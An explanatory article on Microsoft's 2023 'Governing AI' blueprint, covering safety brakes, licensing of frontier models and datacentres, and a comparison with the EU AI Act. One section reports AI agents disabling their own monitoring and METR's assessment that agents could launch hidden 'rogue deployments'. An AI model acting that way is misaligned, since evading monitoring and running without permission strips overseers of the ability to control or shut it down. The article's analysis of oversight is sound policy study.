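# Microsoft's "Governing AI" blueprint and its position on a comprehensive US AI law

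## What did Microsoft propose in May 2023?

On 25 May 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, a policy paper on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. The company asked for mandatory safety brakes on AI that runs critical infrastructure, licences for the most capable AI models and the datacentres behind them, and a new agency to oversee those licences. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, wrote the foreword and presented the paper in Washington the same day.

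Two months earlier OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, had released GPT-4, then one of the most capable language models in the world. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for its exclusive use in a datacentre west of Des Moines, Iowa. The machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training a model. Microsoft then ran GPT-4 on Azure, its cloud service, sold other companies access to it, and built its own products with it. Smith openly described what this meant for the company's place in any future regime, saying "we fit in at every layer" in *Governing AI*, a podcast recording of the launch speech.

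In May 2023, the United States had no general law on AI. Congress had passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in 2020, but it dealt with research and guidance and put no general safety duties on the companies that build AI. That month, the White House met leading AI companies, including Microsoft, and asked them for commitments on safety and security. The Blueprint was partly Microsoft's answer to that request, which is why it contains both promises about the company's own conduct and requests for new law.

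### The five points and the three layers

Microsoft arranged its proposals under five headings:

1. Build on safety frameworks that governments have already written, above all the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body.
2. Require safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Develop a broader body of law that follows the way AI technology itself fits together.
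4. Promote transparency, and give academics and nonprofits access to AI.
5. Set up partnerships between governments and companies that use AI against the social problems that new technology brings.

Only the second and third of these five proposals would have put substantial new legal duties on the AI industry, and Smith told the launch audience that the third was the most substantive part of the paper. An executive order would have been enough for most of the first. The fourth and fifth consist largely of promises by Microsoft and appeals for public money or cooperation.

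That third point depends on dividing AI into three layers. The applications layer consists of the programs people use, such as ChatGPT or a bank's lending software. The model layer beneath it consists of general-purpose models like GPT-4, which many applications can use. The infrastructure layer is the datacentres where developers train and run those models. When someone types a question into Bing Chat, the application passes it to GPT-4, which computes an answer on Microsoft's servers. One company may own all three layers, or a different company may own each.

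Microsoft argued that legal duties should fall on whoever controls the part of the technology where a risk arises. For instance, it is often impossible to test whether a lending tool discriminates until a bank has put a model to that use, so the developer of the underlying model is poorly placed to check. Broadly, Microsoft proposed regulating applications mainly through existing law and requiring licences from the new agency for the most capable models and their datacentres.

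### The NIST framework and government purchasing

NIST had issued its framework in January 2023, after a year and a half of work that Congress ordered in the 2020 act. Microsoft, other companies and civil society groups helped draft it. The framework is voluntary guidance on handling AI risks, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risk, works out where a system could do harm, measures how likely and serious that harm is, and acts on what it finds.

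Microsoft wanted the federal government to use its purchasing power to press suppliers to implement the framework. Under an executive order, the White House budget office would tell agencies to buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from suppliers that attested to meeting a minimum level of implementation. A new programme office at NIST could set that minimum. Microsoft defined critical decision systems as AI that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. This would presumably include software that helps an agency decide who receives a disability benefit, but not software that books its meeting rooms.

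Four months later, Smith presented the idea to a Senate subcommittee, this time as legislation for Congress to enact. *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023) suggested requiring federal contractors to attest to standards drawn from the framework as a condition of bidding. Congress would start with critical decision systems and broaden the requirement as industry practice improved.

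Microsoft proposed a modest rule. Suppliers would attest to their own compliance, with no outside audit, and companies without federal customers would be unaffected. Microsoft cited cybersecurity as a precedent, since the government already used attestation there to raise standards among its suppliers. The rule's effect would have depended mostly on how high the NIST office set the minimum. It would have required little extra work from Microsoft, which promised in the same paper to apply the framework to all its AI services over the summer of 2023. The company also promised that experts independent of the product teams would try to break its high-risk systems before release, a practice called red teaming.

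### Safety brakes

Microsoft used the term "safety brake" for a built-in way to detect unintended behaviour in an AI system and disengage the system or shut it down. Smith liked to compare it to an elevator's brake. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable that held his elevator above a crowd, and a brake caught the car. City building codes later required such brakes. Microsoft wanted a similar rule for AI that manages electricity grids, water systems, emergency response or city traffic, and it proposed four steps.

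First, the government would define which systems need a brake. Being at work in a critical sector would not be enough. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists sixteen such sectors, and plenty of the AI inside them is harmless. As a starting point for discussion Microsoft suggested systems that:

- make choices or carry out actions that affect a large network;
- take in signals from the physical world or direct physical equipment;
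- run autonomously, or at least semi-autonomously; and
- could plausibly do serious damage on a large scale, be it to people and property, to the economy or to the environment.

The "and" matters, because on its natural reading a system has to meet all four criteria before the duty applies.

Second, the developer would have to design the brake into the system. Brakes would differ between systems, but every system would need to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate if it behaved in unintended ways. Smith's foreword assigned this duty to operators, but the body of the Blueprint assigned it to developers, as did Smith's Senate testimony.

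Third, the operator (the "deployer" in Smith's later wording) would test and monitor the system where it was to run, since a model that behaves well in one product may not do so in another. Microsoft wanted it to be "provable" that humans stayed in control at all times. Smith told the senators that deployers should have to prove this, including that they could operate the brakes. This is very hard to prove for software whose behaviour its developers cannot fully predict, and Microsoft offered no method beyond rigorous testing and close coordination between operator, datacentre and regulator.

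Fourth, the system could run only in a licensed datacentre, whose operator would have a separate way to intervene if the brake in the application failed. The datacentre would not have to belong to a large cloud company like Microsoft. A utility could build its own and apply for a licence.

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand across a region. The system reads measurements from substations and power plants, decides how to route power, and opens and closes switches without waiting for approval. It meets all four criteria because it acts on a large network, takes in and directs physical quantities, works at least semi-autonomously, and could black out several cities if it made an error. The developer would therefore have to build in a way to detect problems, such as a run of switching commands that made no sense given the load, and to take the system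 off the controls. The electricity company would have to test that mechanism before launch and regularly afterwards, with the staff who would use it. If the mechanism failed, the datacentre's operator could slow or stop the system from outside.

The same company might also give its office staff an assistant that drafts emails and summarises maintenance reports. That assistant controls nothing physical and cannot cause a blackout, so it would not need a brake, even if it ran on the same model as the grid controller. Microsoft named employee productivity tools and customer service agents as examples of systems it meant to exclude. The duty depends on how the system is used, although the underlying model might need a licence for other reasons.

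Cases in between are harder to classify. An AI that only recommends switching operations, which an engineer then approves with a click, might or might not count as semi-autonomous, depending largely on whether the engineer had time to check the recommendation. Microsoft left such questions to the regulators who would write the definition.

The elevator comparison also leaves out a practical problem. Unlike a stopped elevator, which is safe, a grid still needs a person or system to balance it after its AI controller shuts down. A workable brake would have to hand control quickly to trained people or older equipment, and the operator would have to keep both ready. Microsoft came closest to addressing this when it asked for good human-computer design and for people who knew how to use the brake. The proposal was a precaution. Smith acknowledged in September 2023 that relatively few AI systems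 then had the kind of control over critical systems that would require a brake, but argued that this was no excuse for delay.

### Could an AI override its brake?

Microsoft itself raised the most serious objection to safety brakes, which is that AI systems that become more capable than people might work around them, or predict how their operators will respond at every step and plan accordingly. Otis's elevator could do neither, so the history of elevators doesn't help answer this objection.

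Microsoft's reply relied on tests of the best models of the day, GPT-4 and Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had examined both for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. By Microsoft's account, the testers concluded that neither model could do those things. Microsoft added that the research should continue, that the whole industry should commit to such evaluations, and that governments needed new rules for the most capable models in order to stay ahead of the problem.

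The team behind the tests later took the name METR and continued this work. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. These abilities affect whether a brake would work, because shutting down one copy of a system achieves little if another is running elsewhere.

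Microsoft's concern was about future systems, but the test results available in 2023 covered only two existing ones. Since then AI agents have weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). METR made a broader assessment of agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It judged that those agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found that the agents could not yet make such deployments highly robust against security measures, but it expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

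Microsoft's claim that leading models are unable to interfere with oversight is no longer true, so nobody can now use it to defend safety brakes. But its recommendation to keep testing and to regulate the most capable models before they become dangerous looks better than it did in 2023.

The case for the second brake in the datacentre is probably stronger too. A brake inside the application shares software with the system it is supposed to stop, while a cut-off in the datacentre can work without relying on that system, but only if the AI cannot reach the datacentre's own controls. Microsoft did call for a "separate" layer of protection, but it did not specify how separate, and for a capable agent that may determine whether the brake works at all. The evidence from 2026 comes from AI companies' internal systems, and a power company's defences could be better or worse. Smith has kept to the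 general idea. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* that Smith was calling for an emergency brake in global AI rules in October 2026.

### Transparency and public access

Under the fourth point, Microsoft promised to publish an annual report on how it manages AI and to keep telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. It also supported a national registry of high-risk AI systems, open to public inspection. Each entry would explain in nontechnical language how the operator uses the system and what measures keep it safe and protect people's rights. Microsoft modeled the idea on the register in which the city of Amsterdam explains its own algorithms. The mention of rights suggests that the registry would cover more than the AI systems controlling infrastructure that would need safety brakes, but Microsoft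 did not define which systems were high-risk or say who would have to file the entries.

Microsoft accepted that it might be essential to keep model weights secret. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could use them to run the model. Microsoft also backed a proposed National AI Research Resource, a publicly funded pool of computing power for academics, and wanted universities in allied countries to have access too. It argued that outside researchers hold AI companies to account by studying how their models behave, and that much of this research would not happen unless universities had far more computing power than they could then afford.

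## How would licensing and a new agency have worked?

On 16 May 2023, nine days before Microsoft published the Blueprint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license the most powerful AI models. He wanted "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, and he wanted it to have the power to revoke licences. Microsoft endorsed this call in the Blueprint and proposed licensing the datacentres too.

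Microsoft's case rested largely on the unpredictability of larger models, which had developed some abilities that smaller models lacked and nobody had foreseen. Developers sometimes found a model's limits only by releasing it to a controlled group of users. Microsoft credited American developers with high standards so far, but it did not want public safety to depend on their self-restraint, and it expected some developers to be careless or hostile.

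*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues (2023), made a fuller argument two months later. It argued that dangerous abilities can arise in a model without its developer noticing. Once the model is in wide use, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse, and copies may spread quickly to people who evade the safeguards. The paper argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and called for safety standards, reports from developers to regulators, and some means of enforcement.

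The paper presents licensing as one option for enforcement. Another is a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations. The paper therefore supports regulating frontier models more firmly than it supports licensing them. The main practical difference between the two options is that a licensing agency can stop a release beforehand. The paper is not fully independent of the industry, since its contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, though not all of them necessarily agreed with every claim.

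### Which models would need a licence?

Microsoft wanted to license only "highly capable models", the few general-purpose models at or near the frontier of ability. It proposed to identify them at first by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can estimate this in advance, because the number of arithmetic operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

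Suppose a start-up plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text. This would take about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft did not propose a figure for the licensing threshold, but if the government had set it at 10²⁶ operations, the start-up would have needed a licence.

Microsoft called compute an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last. If a rival reached the same level of ability with a quarter of the computation, it would use 3 × 10²⁵ operations and need no licence, though its model would be just as dangerous. Microsoft therefore wanted to move "in short order" to a threshold based on measured capabilities, such as those that matter for safety and security, though it admitted that setting one would take more research. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so the agency would probably have had to keep some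 compute test to decide who must give notice of a training run.

At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Smith whether the law should cover whichever models were most powerful at the time or every model above a fixed capability threshold. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Smith does not choose between them, but imagines an academic who builds a small open model that does only four things well but could help someone create the next pandemic virus. A fixed threshold would cover that model, which a rule for only the most powerful models would miss. But as training got cheaper, more developers would cross the threshold every year, and the regime would no longer be the small one Microsoft had described.

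### From training run to release

The start-up would notify the agency before training. The start-up would also assess the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, stop at several checkpoints, and have its own staff and outside experts test it extensively before release. If a test halfway through showed an unexpected ability to break into computer networks, the start-up would have to tell the agency promptly, because Microsoft wanted licensees to share any development relevant to safety or security.

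Microsoft was less clear about whether the start-up would need permission to train the model. It wrote of licences to "develop or deploy" highly capable models, but its diagram of the regime showed the model licence applying at deployment. Smith told Ossoff that the licence should mostly cover deployment, with a possible duty to tell the agency when a training run began and ended.

This leaves a gap, because someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer applied to release it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anderljung and colleagues thought governments might need to license development partly for this reason. Microsoft's datacentre licence would have closed some of the gap by requiring good security where models are trained.

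When the start-up asked to release the model, the agency would consider how much risk remained and how well users, regulators and others could manage it. The agency might permit some uses and forbid others. After release, the start-up would keep monitoring the model to check that its safeguards worked and that people stayed in control.

Microsoft described the tests a developer should run, but it did not say which results should lead to a refusal. This is probably the most important omission in the plan, because a developer could test thoroughly, find something alarming and still not know whether it was allowed to sell the product.

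### Licensed datacentres and KY3C

The start-up would also have to use a licensed datacentre, whether rented or its own. Its operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly show that it complied with export controls, the limits on selling or sending technology abroad. Microsoft compared this to the regulation of telecommunications networks.

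After getting its licence, the operator would exchange intelligence about attacks with the developer and the agency. Microsoft also suggested that the operator report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. If the start-up had not notified the agency, the agency could find out from this report.

Microsoft grouped several of these duties under the name KY3C, short for "know your cloud, know your customer, know your content." It modeled them on laws that require banks to verify their customers' identities, judge how risky each customer is, and watch transactions for signs of crime.

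To know its cloud, the start-up would have to use only licensed datacentres. It would need to know its customers mainly when they put the model to sensitive uses. A laboratory that wanted to use the model to help design viruses for gene therapy might have to prove its identity to the start-up, the maker of the application it used, or the datacentre. Microsoft had not settled which of them should collect and keep the data. Smith later acknowledged that lawmakers would have to balance such checks against privacy and freedom of expression.

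Knowing the content meant that people should be able to tell when AI had made or altered a video, image or recording. Smith suggested that the law require deployers to disclose this, at least where there was a significant risk of harm. They could use watermarks or provenance technology, which attaches a record of a file's origin. He was more hesitant about text. He told the senators that people who use AI for a first draft make the words their own, much as politicians do with speeches written by their staff.

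### The Senate hearing and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Smith defended these ideas on 12 September 2023 before the subcommittee that had heard Altman. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had just released a short outline for a US AI law. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would require developers to register with an independent oversight body if they make sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm.

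Smith called the framework a strong and positive step. He also supported replacing Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, with rules that fit AI better. He did not address the proposal for private lawsuits.

Smith's testimony went beyond the Blueprint. In May, Microsoft had wanted applications regulated mainly through existing law, but Smith now asked for licences for "uses in high-risk scenarios" as well as for advanced models. This could have greatly expanded the regime, since a facial recognition system needs a licence under the framework even if it is far from the frontier. Smith did not list the uses. He also asked Congress to consider the effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and proposed that friendly countries accept one another's safety evaluations, as they do for aircraft.

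Smith compared licensing to driver's licences and aircraft certification when he explained it to the senators. "You can't drive a car until you get a license," he said, and a company should likewise need approval before it releases a model. Boeing cannot sell a new aircraft to United Airlines for passenger flights until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it as safe, and Smith imagined the same for a future "GPT-12". The aircraft comparison is closer, because regulators would be assessing a product rather than a person. When Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would then need a separate licence to put such a model into Office, Smith said the licence would mostly be for the model itself.

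Blumenthal took up the aviation example and pointed out that airlines around the world had looked to the United States to approve the redesign of the Boeing 737 MAX after it crashed. But the FAA had also certified the original design, missing a fatal fault despite decades of experience. A new AI agency would start with no experience.

Smith wanted existing agencies to keep a role. He saw no reason, for example, to move drug approvals away from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and he argued that every agency that enforces the law would need to learn how to assess AI. This partly answers Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), which warns that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. Some overlap would remain. If a licensed general-purpose model made a dangerous error in diagnosing a hospital patient, both the FDA and the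 new agency might have grounds to investigate.

Hawley was more interested in Microsoft's conduct at the time than in future law. He pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat from 13, after the chatbot had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Smith declined to commit and said he was not asking for trust, adding, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley replied that no such obligation existed. One might not have helped much, because the tests Microsoft proposed for highly capable models concerned dangerous abilities, and a chatbot can give a child bad advice without them.

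Outside the industry, Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, backed a similar system of tiered federal licences in the institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not act. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as a proposal in September 2024. The two senators later returned with a bill for federal oversight of the most advanced systems, which PYMNTS, a business news site, said ran counter to the White House's policy of minimal regulation.

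### Would licences protect Microsoft from competition?

Many critics suspected that licensing would favour the large AI companies lobbying for it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, described this lobbying as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. They expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Besides harming competition, this could create new risks. A security flaw in one popular model would expose thousands of applications at once, and a hiring tool could reject the same applicant at every employer that used it.

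Guha and colleagues examined the effects of licensing in other industries. They cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and they argue that such costs keep small companies out. However, drug approval requires long clinical trials, which have no close equivalent in Microsoft's plan. Other research links lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. But Guha and colleagues also cite studies in which licensing improved the quality of care.

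Microsoft's main reply was that the threshold would exempt almost everyone. Smith told the senators that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could qualify. The threshold argument is fairly good for models, since a company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford to test the result. The senators also proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff, which would help prevent regulatory capture but would not reduce the cost of compliance.

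The answer is weaker for datacentres. A start-up without its own would have to rent from a licensed operator, quite possibly Microsoft, which might then compete with it, check its customers and report its training runs to the government. Microsoft said that developers would have several vendors to choose from and could build their own facilities, though few start-ups could afford to build. Microsoft would have been well placed to benefit from licensing, but this doesn't show that it proposed licences in order to hurt competitors.

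### What would happen to open models?

Licensing is particularly hard to apply to developers who publish their model weights. They can test a model before release, but afterwards they cannot monitor every copy, identify the users or withdraw the model if someone discovers a danger. An agency that insisted on all the licence conditions would in effect ban open release above the threshold.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought this would make AI less safe, because experience in computer security suggests it is better to deal with flaws in the open. Guha and colleagues similarly worried that licensing would make it harder for users to expose harms. But openness also gives malicious people access to a model, and the publisher cannot repair the copies they already hold.

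Smith told Ossoff that Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its datacentres so that customers could run open models there but not use them for serious harm. These controls would not help with the harder case that Ossoff raised, in which someone loads a small model onto an offline device. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned at the hearing that trying to track every such copy would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale and still fail.

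### Could a government enforce the licences?

Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that malicious developers would ignore the rules, and that monitoring datacentres would work only while training remained expensive. The cost of training an image recognition system to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. It used 384 graphics processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour. Their estimate therefore assumes a price near the bottom of the range, but many organisations could afford even the higher figure.

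They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most. That seems roughly right for any fixed level of capability, but a few years could be valuable if governments and companies used them to prepare defences. That short delay is also a reason for Microsoft's plan to revise the threshold, although revising it would not help with an older level of capability that was still dangerous.

Guha and colleagues described problems that would arise even if developers were honest. Car crash tests imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update models often, and the agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. Carpenter (2024) likewise found that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly if governments apply it simplistically, because the product is hard to define.

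By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it was exploring plans under which a single approval would also cover limited later changes. But these devices have defined medical purposes, unlike general-purpose AI models. The median review of a standard new drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, which would be a long wait for a developer that releases several models a year. Guha and colleagues suggested first trying "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before release.

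Licensing could also face challenges in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation. It also finds that the government would need to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution limits how the government may take that interest away.

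William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company Nvidia, told the senators that no nation or company "controls a chokepoint to AI development". He said that if foreign customers could not buy American chips, they would buy others, programmers would write software for those, and the United States could lose its lead. He added that most trained models would fit on a large USB drive. Nvidia had an interest in selling its chips freely. Dally accepted, however, that governments could regulate how people use and deploy models.

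Smith replied that countries and companies should have clear principles about how others use their technology, and should accept losing some sales over them. He also suggested combining controls on chips, datacentres and models. The US government might let Nvidia export chips to a country it had doubts about, provided that the chips went to a trusted, licensed datacentre that checked its customers and blocked certain uses. This would work only while American technology was better than the alternatives. An agency could refuse to let a company sell a dangerous model in the United States, whatever other countries did, but it could not stop someone abroad from using the same model against Americans.

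### Are licences a "half measure"?

At the hearing, Hartzog used this term for rules that are necessary but insufficient, and that give a false sense of safety without changing companies' financial incentives. His examples included audits, assessments and certifications, which he said companies turn into box-checking exercises. He wanted Congress to hold companies liable for harmful design and impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on them.

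Smith agreed in his opening statement that this was no time for half measures, but most of the conditions he proposed for a licence were assessments and tests of the kind Hartzog had criticised. A licence is stronger than a voluntary certificate because the agency can refuse it, but how much stronger depends on standards that neither Microsoft nor the senators had written. The framework came closer to what Hartzog wanted because it would let people sue, and he praised it for using many tools. He also called for bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. Companies can do both with models far less capable than the frontier models that Microsoft's proposed licence would have covered.

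## How does the plan differ from a law that sorts AI by use?

The European Union already bans some of the practices that Hartzog named. Its AI Act of 2024 prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and some predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, no matter how simple the model is. The Act is the main example of a horizontal use-based law, which covers all sectors and sorts AI systems into risk tiers mainly by how people use them. Colorado passed a narrower law of this kind the same year. The EU's Act applies to American companies, including Microsoft, when they sell AI systems or models in Europe.

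### How the EU's tiers work

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four risk tiers. The top tier is nine banned practices, including social scoring and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Next are high-risk systems, which developers may sell if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems are mostly subject to disclosure rules. For example, a chatbot's developer must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Most AI systems fall into the lowest tier, for which the Act sets no specific requirements.

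Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. The first covers AI systems that are products or safety components of products, where EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product, such as a safety component in a surgical robot. The second covers uses listed in *Annex III* of the Act, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, policing, border control and critical infrastructure.

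A developer can avoid the high-risk duties for a use on that list if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like someone's finances or performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants therefore would not qualify, but software that converts their applications into a standard format might.

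Suppose a software company sells a bank a system that screens mortgage applications. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* lists the main duties that would follow. The company would have to meet requirements on data, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, and have a quality management system. Before the sale, it would also have to complete a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the requirements. The bank would have separate duties as the deployer.

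The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU's governments and Parliament added one during the negotiations. Developers of these models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission says this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and it can also designate others.

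The start-up in the earlier licensing example, which used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model, would exceed the EU's threshold twelvefold, and its more efficient rival, at 3 × 10²⁵, would also exceed it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, both would have to notify the Commission and take steps to make their models safe and secure, even if they published the weights. Neither would need permission to release its model.

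### Which parts apply in December 2026?

The bans and the rules for general-purpose models now apply, but the duties for high-risk systems do not. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin calls this the first formal set of amendments in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The omnibus delayed the duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The software company can therefore sell its mortgage screener in Europe for another year without a conformity assessment.

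The delay was partly because developers did not yet have technical standards for how to comply. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect by adding the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

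### Microsoft's case for existing law

Microsoft started from the assumption that existing law already covers most uses of AI. It wrote that nobody was proposing to let people tell a court, "but Your Honor, a machine made me do it." Its main example was mortgage lending. A bank in the United States may not discriminate by race or gender when it decides who gets a loan. If the bank uses AI for those decisions, the same prohibition applies, and the bank has to make sure the software does not lead to unlawful discrimination.

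Microsoft thought the same was true in every field. It wanted agencies to hire more AI experts so they could enforce their existing rules, and it promised to help its customers use AI lawfully. Smith told the senators that most AI models did discrete tasks, such as translating text, and needed no new legislation.

The two schemes therefore differ mostly in which duties apply by default. The EU imposes new duties on listed uses before anyone is harmed, whatever model the system runs on. Under Microsoft's plan, a company using AI would mostly follow the laws that would apply if its staff did the same job, and the heaviest new duties would fall on whoever builds or hosts a frontier model.

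### Four systems under both schemes

| System | EU AI Act | Microsoft's 2023 plan | Stricter scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage screener | High-risk, because it evaluates creditworthiness; duties start in December 2027 | Existing lending and anti-discrimination law | EU |
| Hiring tool | High-risk, because it filters or evaluates applicants; duties start in December 2027 | Existing employment and anti-discrimination law | EU |
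| Grid controller | High-risk if it counts as a safety component; duties start in December 2027 | Safety brake, testing by the operator, licensed datacentre | Microsoft's, in most cases |
| New frontier model | Notice to the Commission and safety duties, which apply now | Licence, tests before release, licensed datacentre | Microsoft's |

The first two cases, lending and hiring, are fairly clear. The EU's duties apply in addition to its laws against discrimination, and neither system qualifies for the exemption for minor tasks because both profile people. A hiring tool that read candidates' emotions from their faces might even fall under the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. Smith's later call to license some high-risk uses could have brought Microsoft's plan closer to the EU's law if those uses included lending and hiring.

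The grid controller is harder to classify. Annex III covers AI only when developers intend it as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a narrow gateway. The omnibus was meant to make that term more precise. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) say that a system has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and they exclude systems meant solely for optimisation or automation. A developer could argue that its controller only optimises the flow of power. However, the amended definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that could black out several cities probably meets that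 test.

The EU may also cover some grid software that Microsoft would have left out. The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include software that looks for anomalies in grid data and helps staff decide how to distribute load or whether to shut something down. If staff make every decision, the software may not be even semi-autonomous, in which case it would not need a safety brake under Microsoft's criteria.

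### Where the schemes overlap

Several of Microsoft's proposals depend on how AI is used, including safety brakes, the registry and the federal purchasing rule. The mortgage screener's supplier would have to attest that it followed the NIST framework if a federal agency bought the product to decide on government loans, but not if a private bank bought it. Smith also told the senators that AI that makes consequential decisions about vulnerable people should face more oversight than AI that recommends music. The EU's tiers are based on much the same reasoning.

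The EU's AI Act also divides duties by role, with separate rules for developers of models, developers of systems, and deployers. The largest structural difference is at the infrastructure layer, where the Act does not require a licence for datacentres or expressly require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

### What Microsoft told Europe

Smith took the Blueprint to Brussels on 29 June 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of the Act. Smith (2023), in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, fully supported requiring developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test their products and monitor them after sale. He also supported the planned EU database of high-risk systems and the duty to disclose AI-generated content, and he did not object to the risk tiers.

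Microsoft president Brad Smith wanted the EU AI Act to go further on highly capable models and the datacentres behind them. He argued that know-your-customer checks would help companies meet the Act's obligations, although its text did not mention them. He also wanted the G7 countries to agree on a voluntary code, including safety brakes and licensing, to fill the gap until the Act took effect.

Smith suggested that European authorities buying high-risk AI could require suppliers to prove through third-party audits that they met international standards. For US government purchasing, Microsoft had asked only for self-attestation. Smith did not explain the difference, which may simply reflect the EU's longer habit of certifying products. Still, his proposal for Europe suggests that Microsoft did not consider outside audits of AI applications unworkable.

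The EU later drew up a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Microsoft signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Following the code is a practical way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, but they may choose another. Because the Act's duties are mandatory, Microsoft would have had to meet them for its own models even without signing, so its signature is weak evidence of whether it wanted them.

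### Can existing law catch the harm?

A law against discrimination helps a rejected borrower only if someone can detect the discrimination. Suppose a bank's system approves 70% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants with similar incomes and debts. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, which may look reasonable. Only someone with access to thousands of decisions could find the pattern, and the bank may not want to look for it.

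The European Commission makes a similar argument in its guide to the Act. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. The Commission concludes that existing law gives some protection but not enough.

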